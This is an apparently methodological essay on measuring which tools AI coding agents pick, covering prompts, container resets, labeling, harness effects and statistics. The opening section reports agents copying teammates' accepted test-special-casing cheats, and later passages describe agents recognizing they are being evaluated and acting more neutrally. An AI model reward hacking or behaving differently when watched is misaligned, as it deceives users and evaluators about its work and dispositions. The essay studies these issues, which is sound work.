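An agent can also pick up its method from the work around it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct solution would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

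Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. Other agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' code submissions from the previous round, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Comparing 94% with 7% overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because the teams were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents who were told this but had no teammates' work to look at cheated in 30 of 68 cases. A later experiment with the same model gives a fairer estimate of the effect, which is still large: adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

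These results partly fit the idea that agents pursue approval. An agent seeking approval would use the sentence about acceptance and the "accepted" label to learn what will pass. But it should also avoid a method that has failed, and many agents didn't. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. In another, agents could read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, and 68% still copied the cheat. Vaid suggests that a teammate's code also supplies a working method, and models readily copy methods they have just read.

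The effect depended heavily on the text in the agent's context. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammates' work. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32%. The model was the same in every case, so its cheating rate isn't a fixed property.

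Models still differ in how easily they copy a cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but Vaid repeated the main comparison with others. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. This difference may not hold elsewhere. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order with earlier models, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

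Researchers could repeat the experiment with a library in place of the cheat. They would take an agent that normally picks Vitest and show it a teammate's accepted code that uses Jest. Agents that copy a forbidden shortcut would probably copy a permitted library even more readily. If they do, an agent's choices in a project shared with other agents are poor evidence of what it would choose alone.

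## How should a study of tool choice be set up?

Amplifying's first two surveys are useful models for a study of tool choice, partly because the firm published enough detail for readers to see what can go wrong. The first, in February 2026, covered Claude Code, and the second, in March, compared Claude Code with Codex.

### Choosing the categories

An agent's pick is informative only if the agent could reasonably have picked something else. One category Ong and Vikati tested was the API layer, the code that passes data between an application and its server. In the Python project, Claude Code always picked FastAPI, which the project already used. Amplifying later left this category out when it compared February's winners with Fable 5's, because the overall winner depended on which projects were in the survey.

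Researchers can check for real alternatives by running a few trial prompts and listing every product the agent names. Claude Code always picked Vercel for hosting in the two web projects, but across the survey it often offered Netlify or Render as an alternative. Its 100% rate for Vercel is therefore evidence about the agent, while the project mostly explains its 100% rate for FastAPI.

One or two settled categories, such as payments, are still worth including as a check on the set-up. If Stripe's share suddenly fell from 91% to 60%, researchers should look for a fault in the experiment before concluding that the agent's preferences had changed.

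The products in a category should also compete with each other. In Amplifying's July survey, Fable 5 named Neon in 33% of its database answers but never picked it. Neon hosts PostgreSQL databases, so the agent could choose PostgreSQL and leave the choice of host for later. In 40% of the answers, the agent named no host. A study with one field for "database" would make Neon appear to have lost to PostgreSQL, even though the two don't compete. Separate fields for the technology and the host would avoid this.

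### Writing the prompts

No prompt should name a tool, and each request needs several phrasings so that one unusual wording doesn't decide the result. The February survey used five phrasings per category, including questions such as "what testing framework works best with this stack" and instructions such as "add user authentication".

Researchers should report results for questions and instructions separately, because developers usually want advice when they ask a question and code when they give an instruction. A prompt's wording can also rule out some answers without naming a product. Fable 5 always picked PostHog when asked which feature-flag service to use, but it wrote its own feature flags in 32 of 36 answers to the other four phrasings. The word "service" probably explains much of the difference, since a developer who asks for a service has already decided not to build one. PostHog's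 27% share of the category therefore depends heavily on how many of the five prompts asked for a service.

The word "platform" has the same problem. In one of the March prompts, Ong asked for "the best platform for this stack", and both agents recommended a commercial product. A neutral question would be "how should we handle feature flags?", paired with the instruction "add feature flags".

Researchers can also test whether an agent installs what it recommends. Claude Code ended its answer to the platform question by offering to set up PostHog, so a researcher could reply "yes" and see what it installs. However, the agent might install PostHog only because it had already named it.

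### Choosing the projects

Amplifying found that Fable 5's top pick changed with the project in 13 of 20 categories, so researchers can't generalize from a single project. Ong and Vikati argue that three or four projects are enough to produce stable patterns. But none of their projects used Ruby on Rails, and when Ong added one that did in March, Rails libraries were the top picks in some categories.

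Researchers also need to know what each project contains. In one of the February survey's example answers, Claude Code installed interface components in InvoiceTracker and said it would match "your existing Tailwind setup". Tailwind is a styling tool, and another of the survey's questions was which styling tool this project should use. If Tailwind was already installed, that choice had partly been made before the agent was asked. Otherwise, the agent had made a false assumption or found something left over from an earlier run.

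A lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package, can be another clue because it usually shows which package manager the project uses. A study of package managers should therefore leave it out. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) recommends deciding deliberately whether to include a lockfile, because an agent that has one is doing a different task from an agent that must choose packages itself. Researchers can measure a clue's effect by running the same prompt in two copies of a project that differ only in that clue.

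The folder's name matters too. Microsoft tested whether agents would choose Azure, its cloud service, when the prompt named no provider. It ran one test under the username "azureuser", which put "azure" in the file paths the agent saw. The agent picked Azure, and Microsoft couldn't tell whether it would have done so anyway. Microsoft also found that agents skipped login systems and simplified error handling in folders with names like "poc" (proof of concept) or "demo". It recommends a neutral path such as /workspace/project.

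The operating system can influence even larger choices. When Microsoft gave four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows, several chose .NET, Microsoft's own framework, on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Microsoft gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unclear. Researchers should at least run their study on the operating system most common among the developers they want to describe.

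### Resetting everything between runs

If one run leaves changes behind, the next agent may treat them as part of the project. Ong and Vikati cleaned the project after every prompt with `git checkout .`, which restores changed files, and `git clean -fd`, which deletes new ones. These commands miss changes that the agent has staged, meaning marked for the next saved version. In March, Ong replaced `git checkout .` with `git reset --hard`, which removes staged changes too. Neither method undoes changes that the agent has already saved as a new version, and both leave files that the project tells Git to ignore, which usually include installed packages and secret keys.

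Git can't undo changes outside the project folder either. One example answer in the February survey includes a command that installs Railway's program for the whole machine, and another includes a command that makes pnpm available everywhere. If the agent ran those commands on a machine that Ong and Vikati reused, later agents could have found Railway and pnpm, both leading picks in the survey, already installed. There is no evidence that this affected the results.

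Amplifying has had at least one problem of this general kind. It writes in its Fable 5 report that it collected the Python project's runs again after "a June contamination issue", but doesn't explain what contaminated them. Amplifying has since published *Six boundaries to check when sandboxing coding agents*, a guide based on its own benchmarks.

The safest method is to start every run in a new container, an isolated copy of a prepared system, and delete it afterwards. This removes installed programs, running servers and any notes the harness keeps in the user's home folder. It doesn't remove anything the agent created in an online account, so each run needs either a fresh account or none. Researchers can test the isolation by running the same prompts at the start and end of a batch. If the agent's choices differ more between those two sets of runs than between ordinary repeats, something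 may be carrying over from earlier runs.

The container's settings can also affect which tools an agent picks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing resources given to agents can change benchmark scores by more than the gap between leading models. In one task, some models began by installing several large Python packages, and the container failed during installation when it had little memory. An agent could still have solved the task by writing the mathematics itself. A small container could therefore make an agent look as if it preferred custom builds.

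### Deciding what the agent can find out

An agent can also find information that the researchers didn't mean to provide. NIST calls this solution contamination when it helps an agent solve a test, and lists a project's Git history and the internet as two sources. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful answers on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor closed off the Git history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

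Access to a project's Git history and the web can affect which tools an agent chooses, even though a tool-choice study has no correct answer for it to find. If a project once used Redis, its Git history will show that even after someone has deleted the code. Researchers should therefore give each project a new history with a single commit.

Many developers let their agents search the web, so blocking web access would make the study less realistic. It might also stop an agent from installing anything. It is usually better to leave access on, record every page the agent opens, and repeat some runs with searching turned off but package downloads still allowed. Researchers should also block the agent from opening their own earlier results. Ong and Vikati published their prompts and the resulting picks on GitHub, where an agent looking for advice could find them.

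The agent may work out who is testing it. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent called OpenClaw identified the institute by name from inside an isolated environment, despite some countermeasures, and inferred who one of the operators was. This matters most in a study of self-favoring, because a model that knows it is being tested for bias might choose more neutrally than usual. File names, account names and network addresses shouldn't reveal the study's purpose or who runs it.

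### Turning answers into labels

Once the runs are finished, someone has to decide what each agent picked, which can be difficult even for a careful reader. An agent may recommend one product for applications on Amazon's cloud and another for all others, or name a product only in passing. Ong cites an answer about storing secret keys that suggests sharing a key through 1Password, a password manager. A program that searches for product names could wrongly count this as a pick.

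Ong's first labels in March came from a program of this kind, and a spot check suggested it was about 90% accurate. He then reviewed all 1,470 responses by hand and corrected 224 labels, an error rate of about 15%. Even a careful spot check could have overestimated the accuracy by this much. In a random check of 50 answers, a program that is 85% accurate will score 90% or better about one time in five.

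In February, when Claude Code labeled its own answers, Ong and Vikati checked 50 labels by hand and found about 85% of them correct. If that rate holds for all 2,073 picks, roughly 300 labels are wrong. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that their published margins of error don't account for labeling errors, and that Claude could be biased when it labels its own answers. To test for such bias, researchers could have another company's model label the same answers without telling it which agent wrote them, then settle the disagreements by hand.

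VIBench had a more thorough check, in which the two labelers reached a kappa of 0.91 on their 400 outputs. Cohen's kappa measures how much two labelers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two labelers agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each labels 20 of 100 answers as custom builds and the other 80 as products, and they agree on 90. By chance, they would both say "custom build" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "product" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. To reach 0.91 with the same mix of labels, they would have to agree on about 97 answers.

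A high kappa means that two people applied a rule the same way, but the rule could still be bad. VIBench's labelers also had an easier job, because they were identifying vendors in finished code, where libraries and web addresses are clear evidence. People are more likely to disagree about which of four products an agent recommended most strongly.

### What counts as a custom build?

Researchers need to decide what counts as a custom build before they see the results. In one February example, Claude Code installed Stripe's package and wrote code to handle payments with it, and Ong and Vikati labeled the answer "Stripe". Ong's March rule counted any answer in which the agent "writes actual code" as a custom build, which, read literally, would include this one. Ong presumably meant code that does the job without a product, but someone repeating his study would have to guess.

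A better record would have three fields: the products the code uses, whether the agent wrote the main functionality itself, and the products the answer only mentions. An answer that uses Redis but falls back on a homemade cache would then count as both using a product and writing the functionality itself, and readers could classify it by their own definition.

How a study groups picks also affects its results. Amplifying reports that custom builds made up 64% of Fable 5's picks for login systems, but this figure combines several designs. The most common one, which keeps login details in the browser, accounted for only 20%. Combining the designs is reasonable in a study of whether agents build their own tools or adopt existing ones. It is less reasonable in a ranking of individual products, which counts Clerk and Auth0 separately even though both sell hosted logins.

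### Choosing the denominator

The rate of custom builds depends on whether they are counted as a share of all responses or only of those with an identifiable pick. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 77 custom builds in the February survey, which is 9.5% of its 810 responses, as Ong and Vikati's report gives it, but 11.0% of the 699 with an identifiable pick, as Amplifying's Fable 5 report gives it. Comparing Opus 4.6's 11.4% in the February report with Fable 5's 21.4% in July mixes the two measures and shows a rise of 10 percentage points. The rise is 7.7 points as a share of picks and 8.7 points as a share of responses.

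For feature flags, the choice of denominator even changes which model builds most often. These counts are worked out from the percentages in the two reports:

| Model | Responses | Identifiable picks | Custom builds | Share of picks | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 29 | 19 | 66% | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | 45 | 28 | 18 | 64% | 40% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45 | 23 | 18 | 78% | 40% |

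Opus 4.6 wrote one fewer custom build than Sonnet 4.5. Custom builds make up a much larger share of Opus 4.6's picks only because fewer of its answers contained a pick.

In the March study, which used all responses as its denominator, Opus 4.6 wrote its own feature flags 41% of the time. That looks like a large drop when compared with February's 78%, but like no change when compared with 40%. The prompts and some of the projects were different, so the close match with 40% may be a coincidence.

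A mislabeled denominator can be even more confusing. One table in the February report appears to show all three models choosing pnpm 100% of the time, although pnpm accounted for only 56% of package-manager picks. The table's figures match the share of responses that contained any identifiable pick, so they seem to be under the wrong heading. Publishing the counts beside every percentage makes such mistakes easier to catch.

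### Answers without a pick

In the February survey, 357 of the 2,430 responses had no identifiable pick:

| What happened | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked a clarifying question | 136 | 38% |
| No tool appeared in the answer | 71 | 20% |
| The agent asked for permission | 68 | 19% |
| The answer was empty or very short | 61 | 17% |
| The agent misunderstood the request | 21 | 6% |

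Dropping responses without a pick can skew the results because they are unevenly spread across categories. Every package-manager answer contained a pick, but 41% of feature-flag answers and 39% of background-job answers didn't. The remaining results would favor agents that install their usual favorite over those that first ask how many users the application will have and would choose accordingly.

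Researchers can show how much the missing picks might matter by calculating the two extremes. For feature flags, the custom-build rate of 69% would fall to 41% if none of the answers without a pick had ended in a custom build, and rise to 81% if all of them had.

It is better to prevent missing picks where possible. Granting file-editing permission in advance would prevent most of the permission requests. When an agent asks a clarifying question, researchers can record it and then send a standard reply, such as "use your best judgment". A more specific reply could determine the agent's pick. For example, one agent asked whether background jobs had to survive a restart, and answering "no" would have favored the simplest option.

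Empty answers need their own label because an automatic scorer can easily misclassify them. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that τ-bench, a test of AI agents, counted empty responses as successes. A tool-choice study would make a similar mistake if it treated "no package installed" as a custom build.

### How many times to repeat each prompt

The February survey's two stability figures, 76% across phrasings and 73% across three identical runs, measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether rewording a prompt matters more than running it again. The first compares the most common pick for each phrasing, which smooths out differences between individual runs. For login systems, for example, the most common pick was the same for all five phrasings, but three identical runs agreed only 60% of the time.

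Requiring three runs to agree is also a stricter test than requiring two. In February, exactly two of the three runs agreed in a further 25% of cases, and all three differed in 2.5%, so two runs picked at random would agree about 81% of the time. Results from studies that ran everything twice should be compared with that 81%.

Three runs are enough for payments, where 87% of the sets agreed completely, but not for contested categories. If an agent picks one tool 60% of the time and a competitor 40% of the time, the competitor will be picked in a majority of three runs about 35% of the time, and in a majority of 15 runs about 21% of the time. Researchers could start with three runs everywhere and add more where the picks vary, as long as they set the rule for adding runs in advance. Otherwise, they might stop when they like the result.

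### A checklist

Before collecting data:

- Confirm that each category has at least two suitable products for each project.
- Write several questions and several instructions per category, without words like "service" that rule out a custom build.
- Search the projects, their histories and their file paths for clues.
- Start each run in a new container, and record the versions of the model, harness and operating system.
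- Write down the rules for picks, custom builds and answers without a pick.

Before publishing:

- Have two people label a random sample independently, and report their kappa.
- Give counts for each project and prompt type, including the answers without a pick.
- Report how often identical runs agree.
- Release the prompts, projects and full transcripts so that others can relabel them.

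## How can agents built on different models be compared fairly?

When Ong compared Claude Code with Codex, Claude Code picked Bun in 19 of 30 answers and Codex in 4 of 30. He described the only variable as "which agent answers", but this combined several differences, any of which could have contributed to the gap. The models differed, each ran in its own maker's harness, and Codex seems to have searched the web where Claude Code relied on memory.

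A developer choosing between the two products may not care which part is responsible, but someone who wants to know what Opus 4.6 prefers has to separate the model's effect from that of the rest of the product. Ong and Vikati acknowledged that their July survey measured "each vendor's shipped experience, not the bare model".

### Running every model in every harness

The standard remedy is a crossed design, in which researchers run each model in each harness. Two models and two harnesses make four combinations, but comparing Claude Code with Codex covers only two of them.

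Suppose model A picks a certain tool in 60% of runs in its own maker's harness, while model B picks it in 10% of runs in its own. The cause of this 50-point gap depends on the two missing combinations. These invented figures show three possibilities:

| Source of the gap | A in A's harness | A in B's harness | B in A's harness | B in B's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the model | 60% | 55% | 15% | 10% |
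| Mostly the harness | 60% | 15% | 55% | 10% |
| The pairing | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the model is mostly responsible, replacing A with B lowers the rate by 45 points in either harness, while changing the harness lowers it by only 5. If the harness is mostly responsible, the two figures swap. In the last row, model A favors the tool only in its own harness, so replacing A with B lowers the rate by 50 points there and doesn't change it in B's harness. The effect of the model then depends on the harness, which statisticians call an interaction.

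*MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of language models on medical tasks, gives a formula for scores that works equally well for pick rates:

y(m, h, s) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, s)

Here y is the result for model m in harness h on run s, and μ is the average of all results. α is the model's effect, β is the harness's effect, γ is their interaction, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. With only one run per combination, researchers can't tell γ from ε.

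Crossed designs are practical even with commercial harnesses. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) ran seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in both Claude Code and Tencent's CodeBuddy Code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) crossed four models with two harnesses to test whether agents call a project's existing functions or write them again, a question closely related to custom builds. But nobody seems to have published a study of tool choice that runs Claude and GPT models in both Claude Code and Codex.

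### How much does the harness matter?

Most of the evidence is about how many programming tasks an agent solves, not which tools it picks. Even the estimates of tasks solved vary widely.

The largest difference between harnesses running the same model comes from *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), which lists nine Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries that all used Opus 4.6. Their success rates ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. The researchers work at Tessl, which has built its own harness. The leaderboard entries also aren't a controlled experiment, since each team can tune its harness for the model it submits.

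Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated how much models and harnesses each contribute to differences in ability between leaderboard entries. Across 166 SWE-bench Verified entries, the analysis attributed 53% of the variance to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to their pairing. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data could hardly separate the model's effect from the harness's. Among the 35 entries where models and harnesses overlapped, the harness's share was only 14%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. On the newer Terminal-Bench 2.0, where more of the entries overlapped, the harness's share was 8%.

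Two harnesses can differ by 20 points even if the harness explains only a small share of the variance in leaderboard scores, because leaderboards include both weak and strong models, whose abilities vary widely. Between two leading models of similar ability, the choice of harness could easily affect scores more than the choice of model.

Some apparent harness effects are also run-to-run variation. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated runs unchanged. Swapping the harness changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

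Zarzycki (2026), in *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, found an interaction strong enough to reverse a ranking. These are the numbers of issues that two small models solved out of the same 411:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 88 | 79 |
| Qwen | 62 | 101 |

Someone who tested only one of these harnesses would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model is better. Zarzycki kept only one run per combination, so repeated runs might change the exact figures. But a reversal this large is unlikely to be noise.

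### Habits that come from the harness

For a study of dispositions, changes in how agents work may matter more than changes in how often they succeed. In Zarzycki's grid of four models and five harnesses, the share of an agent's actions spent on planning depended most on the harness, while the shares spent on reading and editing depended most on the specific combination of model and harness.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed between harnesses by at most 8 points, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, although the harnesses may not all count it the same way. The two models finished with a plausible but wrong solution six and eight times in the OpenHands harness, and never in the other two. A researcher who had seen only the OpenHands results might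 have described both models as overconfident.

One of Zarzycki's examples shows that models can respond differently to the same problem in a harness. Codex CLI instructed models to edit files with a patch command that was missing from the list of available actions. After the harness rejected the command, OpenAI's gpt-oss requested it again in 91.5% of runs, while Qwen did so in 7.7%. The faulty instruction came from the harness, but the repeated requests look like a tendency of gpt-oss, which would not have been visible in a harness that offered the command.

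The closest evidence on tool choice comes from *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, which repeated its agentic test in a second harness. The self-favoring scores of the seven affiliated models changed by 2 to 8 points overall, less than the differences between many of the models. The main exception was Nova Pro's large drop on plain requests. Both harnesses were general-purpose, and a maker's own harness could have a larger effect, especially if its instructions recommend the maker's products.

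### Is a neutral harness fair?

The simplest way to rule out the harness as the cause of differences between agents is to run every model in the same independent harness, such as OpenCode. This is a good way to study models, but it doesn't test the product people use. If Claude picked Bun less often in OpenCode than in Claude Code, Claude Code's users would still get Bun at the higher rate.

A shared harness can also suit some models better than others. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), developers reportedly optimize some models, including Claude, for particular harnesses during training. A model that struggles with unfamiliar actions might fail to install a library and end up writing the feature itself. Researchers could mistake this for a preference for custom builds.

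It is therefore better to run each model both in its maker's harness and in at least one shared harness. If Claude picks Bun more often than GPT does in both settings, the cause is probably the model. If the gap appears only when each model runs in its maker's harness, the cause is probably a harness or a particular pairing of model and harness. Bulut recommends running every new model in a fixed reference harness and a few strong models in every new harness, so that the results overlap.

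Even the name of a harness doesn't fully describe the test conditions. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) changed how one harness managed the text it sent to the model, and every model tested completed more tasks. In the Tencent study, one of Claude Opus 4.8's scores in Claude Code came from runs with an added instruction to finish in one pass without asking questions. In a study of tool choice, giving that instruction to only one model would make it ask fewer clarifying questions and probably pick tools more often.

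### Keeping the other conditions equal

Web access is easy to overlook because harnesses either include it by default or leave it out. In July, Claude Code and GLM's harness could search the web but the Kimi set-up couldn't, so Kimi had to answer from memory. This may explain some of its differences from the other two. Researchers can give every agent the same search service, or test all of them with and without one. The agents should also start from the same container, with the same software installed.

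Sampling settings control how a model turns its probabilities into text. A higher temperature, for example, makes unlikely answers more common. Many models also have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* left such settings at each company's default, so Kimi K3 ran in July at maximum effort. Defaults are a sensible choice for comparing products. Setting every model to the same number isn't necessarily fairer, because a temperature of 0.7 may not produce the same amount of variety in two models. A small extra test at another setting would show whether the conclusion depends on the setting.

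The language of the prompts can change how similar two agents appear, so results from English prompts may not hold in other languages. In July, each pair of the three agents agreed on the top pick less often in Chinese (45% to 52% of the time) than in English.

Researchers need to control the harness version as carefully as the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* points out that harness code changes much faster than companies retrain models, and that an update can change which actions are available or when the agent stops. Researchers should switch off automatic updates and report exact versions, as Ong did (Claude Code 2.1.78 and Codex CLI 0.114.0). Even with the harness version fixed, the company that serves the model can change the model's default settings without changing the model's name.

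The collection date matters for the same reason, as the gap between Amplifying's February and June surveys showed. In March, Claude Code repeatedly hit a usage limit, so Ong collected its missing answers in later runs. If a vendor had changed its prices in between, that could have affected one agent's answers more than the other's. Ong and Vikati collected all their July answers on a single day, but ran the prompts in a fixed order. Alternating the agents and shuffling the prompts would spread the effect of any change evenly. In a long project, researchers can also rerun an old model in its old harness at the end to check whether its picks have changed.

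### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognizes a test may choose what it predicts will look good, as Højmark and colleagues saw in early trials. If one model recognizes tests more often than another, it could look less biased for that reason alone, making the comparison unfair.

As a precaution in July, Ong and Vikati gave the working folders anonymous names and removed settings that identified the benchmark. But AISI's OpenClaw experiment showed that hiding labels may not be enough. A tiny project with no history and a general question about databases still looks artificial.

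Researchers can search each model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and report how often they occur. Discarding those runs would leave a sample that is no longer random, and it would miss cases where a model suspects a test without writing it down. A stronger check is to repeat some prompts in a realistic project, with a long history and unfinished work. If both projects offer equally suitable tools and a model favors its maker more in the realistic one, the bare project may have understated the tendency.

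### What control models can correct

Gemini may often pick Google's storage service because the service suits the task, because it is popular, or because the wording of the prompt points towards it. All three influences also apply to a control model that receives the same prompt in the same harness, so subtracting the rate at which the control picks the service removes whatever they contribute to both models' picks. Kimi and GLM are weaker controls for Claude Code in the July survey because each ran in a different harness.

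Subtraction can't remove influences that affect the models differently, such as differences in training data. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* acknowledges that controls can't fully remove the effects of market dominance, task fit or documentation. A control model with no known tie to a vendor also isn't necessarily neutral. If it had learned from Gemini's answers, it might share Gemini's preference for Google, and Gemini's score would be too low.

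The choice of controls adds uncertainty that the usual margins of error leave out. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an agentic score of +39.2 points, with a 95% interval from 33.7 to 44.4, but the score ranges from +29.6 to +53.6 depending on which of the three controls are included. The interval is narrower because it reflects only variation between runs and takes the three controls as given. For GPT-5.4, the score ranges from +1.5 to +11.8, so its self-favoring can look negligible or substantial depending on the controls. Publishing the result against each control separately lets readers see how much the score depends on that choice.

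### How certain is the Bun gap?

Claude Code picked Bun in 63.3% of its answers and Codex in 13.3%, a difference of 50 points. If all the answers were independent, the usual 95% interval for the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, each based on n answers, would be:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 30 answers per agent, this gives 50 ± 21 points, or about 29 to 71.

However, the answers weren't independent. Ong wrote five phrasings, used them in two projects and ran each combination three times. An agent that recommends Bun on the first run will probably recommend it on the second, so the extra runs add less information than new prompts would. Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

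design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. If three runs of the same prompt correlate at 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the 30 answers carry as much information as 11 or 12 independent ones. The margin of error grows by √2.6, or about 1.6, and the interval widens to about 16 to 84.

The figure of 0.8 is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if all three runs always agreed, the interval would be about 13 to 87. Repetition therefore can't account for the gap, though it leaves its size very uncertain.

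The phrasings could matter more. Each one accounts for six answers per agent, and one asked for "something faster", which favors Bun. If the six answers to a phrasing correlated at 0.8, the design effect would be 5 and the interval would run from about 3 to 97. This calculation is rough because there are only five phrasings, but it shows why running thirty prompts once would measure the gap more precisely than running ten prompts three times. A few repeats are still needed to measure run-to-run variation.

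There is also an effect in the other direction. Both agents answered the same prompts, and a prompt that leads one towards Bun may do the same to the other. In that case the gap varies less from prompt to prompt than either agent's rate does, which narrows the interval. A clustered bootstrap accounts for both effects by resampling whole groups of answers:

1. Put all six answers to one prompt in one project, three from each agent, into a group. The Bun data has ten groups.
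2. Draw ten groups at random, allowing the same group to come up more than once.
3. Calculate the gap between the agents in this new sample.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

With only ten groups, the interval tends to be somewhat too narrow, and grouping by phrasing would be safer if there were more phrasings. The right group also depends on the question. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* resampled complete runs in its agentic test. This keeps the files of one project together but counts five runs of the same task as separate evidence, so the intervals describe the paper's 20 tasks better than they describe programming tasks in general.

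These calculations support the claim that the two products differed on prompts like these in March. They don't show whether the model or the harness caused the gap, and running a thousand more prompts in the same set-up wouldn't either.

### Testing many categories at once

Ong compared the agents in 12 categories. If the agents didn't differ and a researcher tested each category separately at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Testing every product in each category would raise that chance further.

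The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 12 categories, a result needs a p-value below about 0.0042. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the agents behaved alike. With a design effect of 2.6, the Bun gap has a p-value of about 0.0040, so it only just passes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a study reports as real. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiply each by the number of tests and divide it by its rank. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* used this method to compare its two harnesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +16.3 in OpenCode and +8.1 in the other harness, a difference with a p-value of 0.029. That would have been low enough to count as a clear difference if it were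 the only test, but it was the second smallest of seven p-values. The corrected value was 0.029 × 7 / 2, or about 0.10, so the study didn't count the difference as clear.

Predictions made in advance need less correction than patterns found afterwards. Ong chose two of his categories because of the Statsig and Bun purchases, so he had questions about those products before he saw the gaps. Codex's lean towards Cloudflare's image service is one of many differences a reader could have noticed in the results, so it needs confirmation on new prompts.

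### Randomizing what the agent chooses between

Real products differ in price, quality, reputation and ownership all at once, so even a fully crossed comparison can't show which of these features an agent responds to. Researchers who study AI shopping agents solve this by varying the features at random.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) had agents shop on an imitation web store that listed eight products in each category. In 500 versions of each category, it randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored". Because these changes were random, a product's true appeal couldn't explain why a lower price or a label changed how often agents picked it.

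*PriceBench* (2026) applied similar methods to 28 models acting as booking agents. It estimated from their bookings how strongly each model reacted to price, how many dollars it would pay for other features, and which brands it preferred. It also examined whether knowing a model's maker helped predict any of these results. *Toolflation* (2026) isolated the effect of product descriptions by having agents choose between tools with random code names, listed in random order, and telling them that every tool cost the same.

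In a version for coding agents, researchers could ask the agent to pick a hosting service and give it a catalog of four invented ones. For every run, they would randomly assign each service a monthly price, response time, name, owner and place in the list. The owner could be the agent's maker, a competitor or an independent company. The agent would have to install its choice, and the transcript would show whether it had read the catalog.

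The same rule that economists use for human choices would then turn the picks into estimates. Each service gets a value:

U = −a × price + b × quality + c × (1 if the agent's maker owns it, otherwise 0) + effects of name and position

The probability of picking a service is exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all four. The ratio c/a is the extra price, in dollars a month, at which the agent is equally likely to pick its maker's service or an otherwise identical independent one. It measures how much more of the user's money the agent will spend to use its maker's service, and c/b measures how much quality it will give up.

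These ratios make agents easier to compare than pick rates do. Suppose two agents produce these invented estimates:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each extra dollar (−a) | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Effect of the maker's ownership (c) | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Picks its maker's service over an identical one | 62% | 73% |
| Extra monthly price it accepts (c/a) | $5 | $5 |

Both agents trade the user's money for tools their maker owns at the same rate, but Agent 2 chooses more consistently, so a count of picks would make it look more self-favoring. Greater consistency multiplies a and c by the same factor, so it cancels out of their ratio.

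Invented tool names are better for measuring how ownership affects an agent's choice. An agent whose model was trained on text about Bun will draw on that knowledge, and it may disregard a catalog that lists a different owner. A separate test can measure the effect of reputation by randomly assigning real names to the same descriptions.

Who owns a service can also affect an agent's judgment for innocent reasons. The agent might expect its maker's service to be more reliable, or trust any large technology company. The catalog should therefore give the same evidence of reliability for every service, and researchers should run the experiment with models from several makers. The results show self-favoring if Claude pays extra only for Anthropic's services and GPT only for OpenAI's, but not if both pay extra for OpenAI's.

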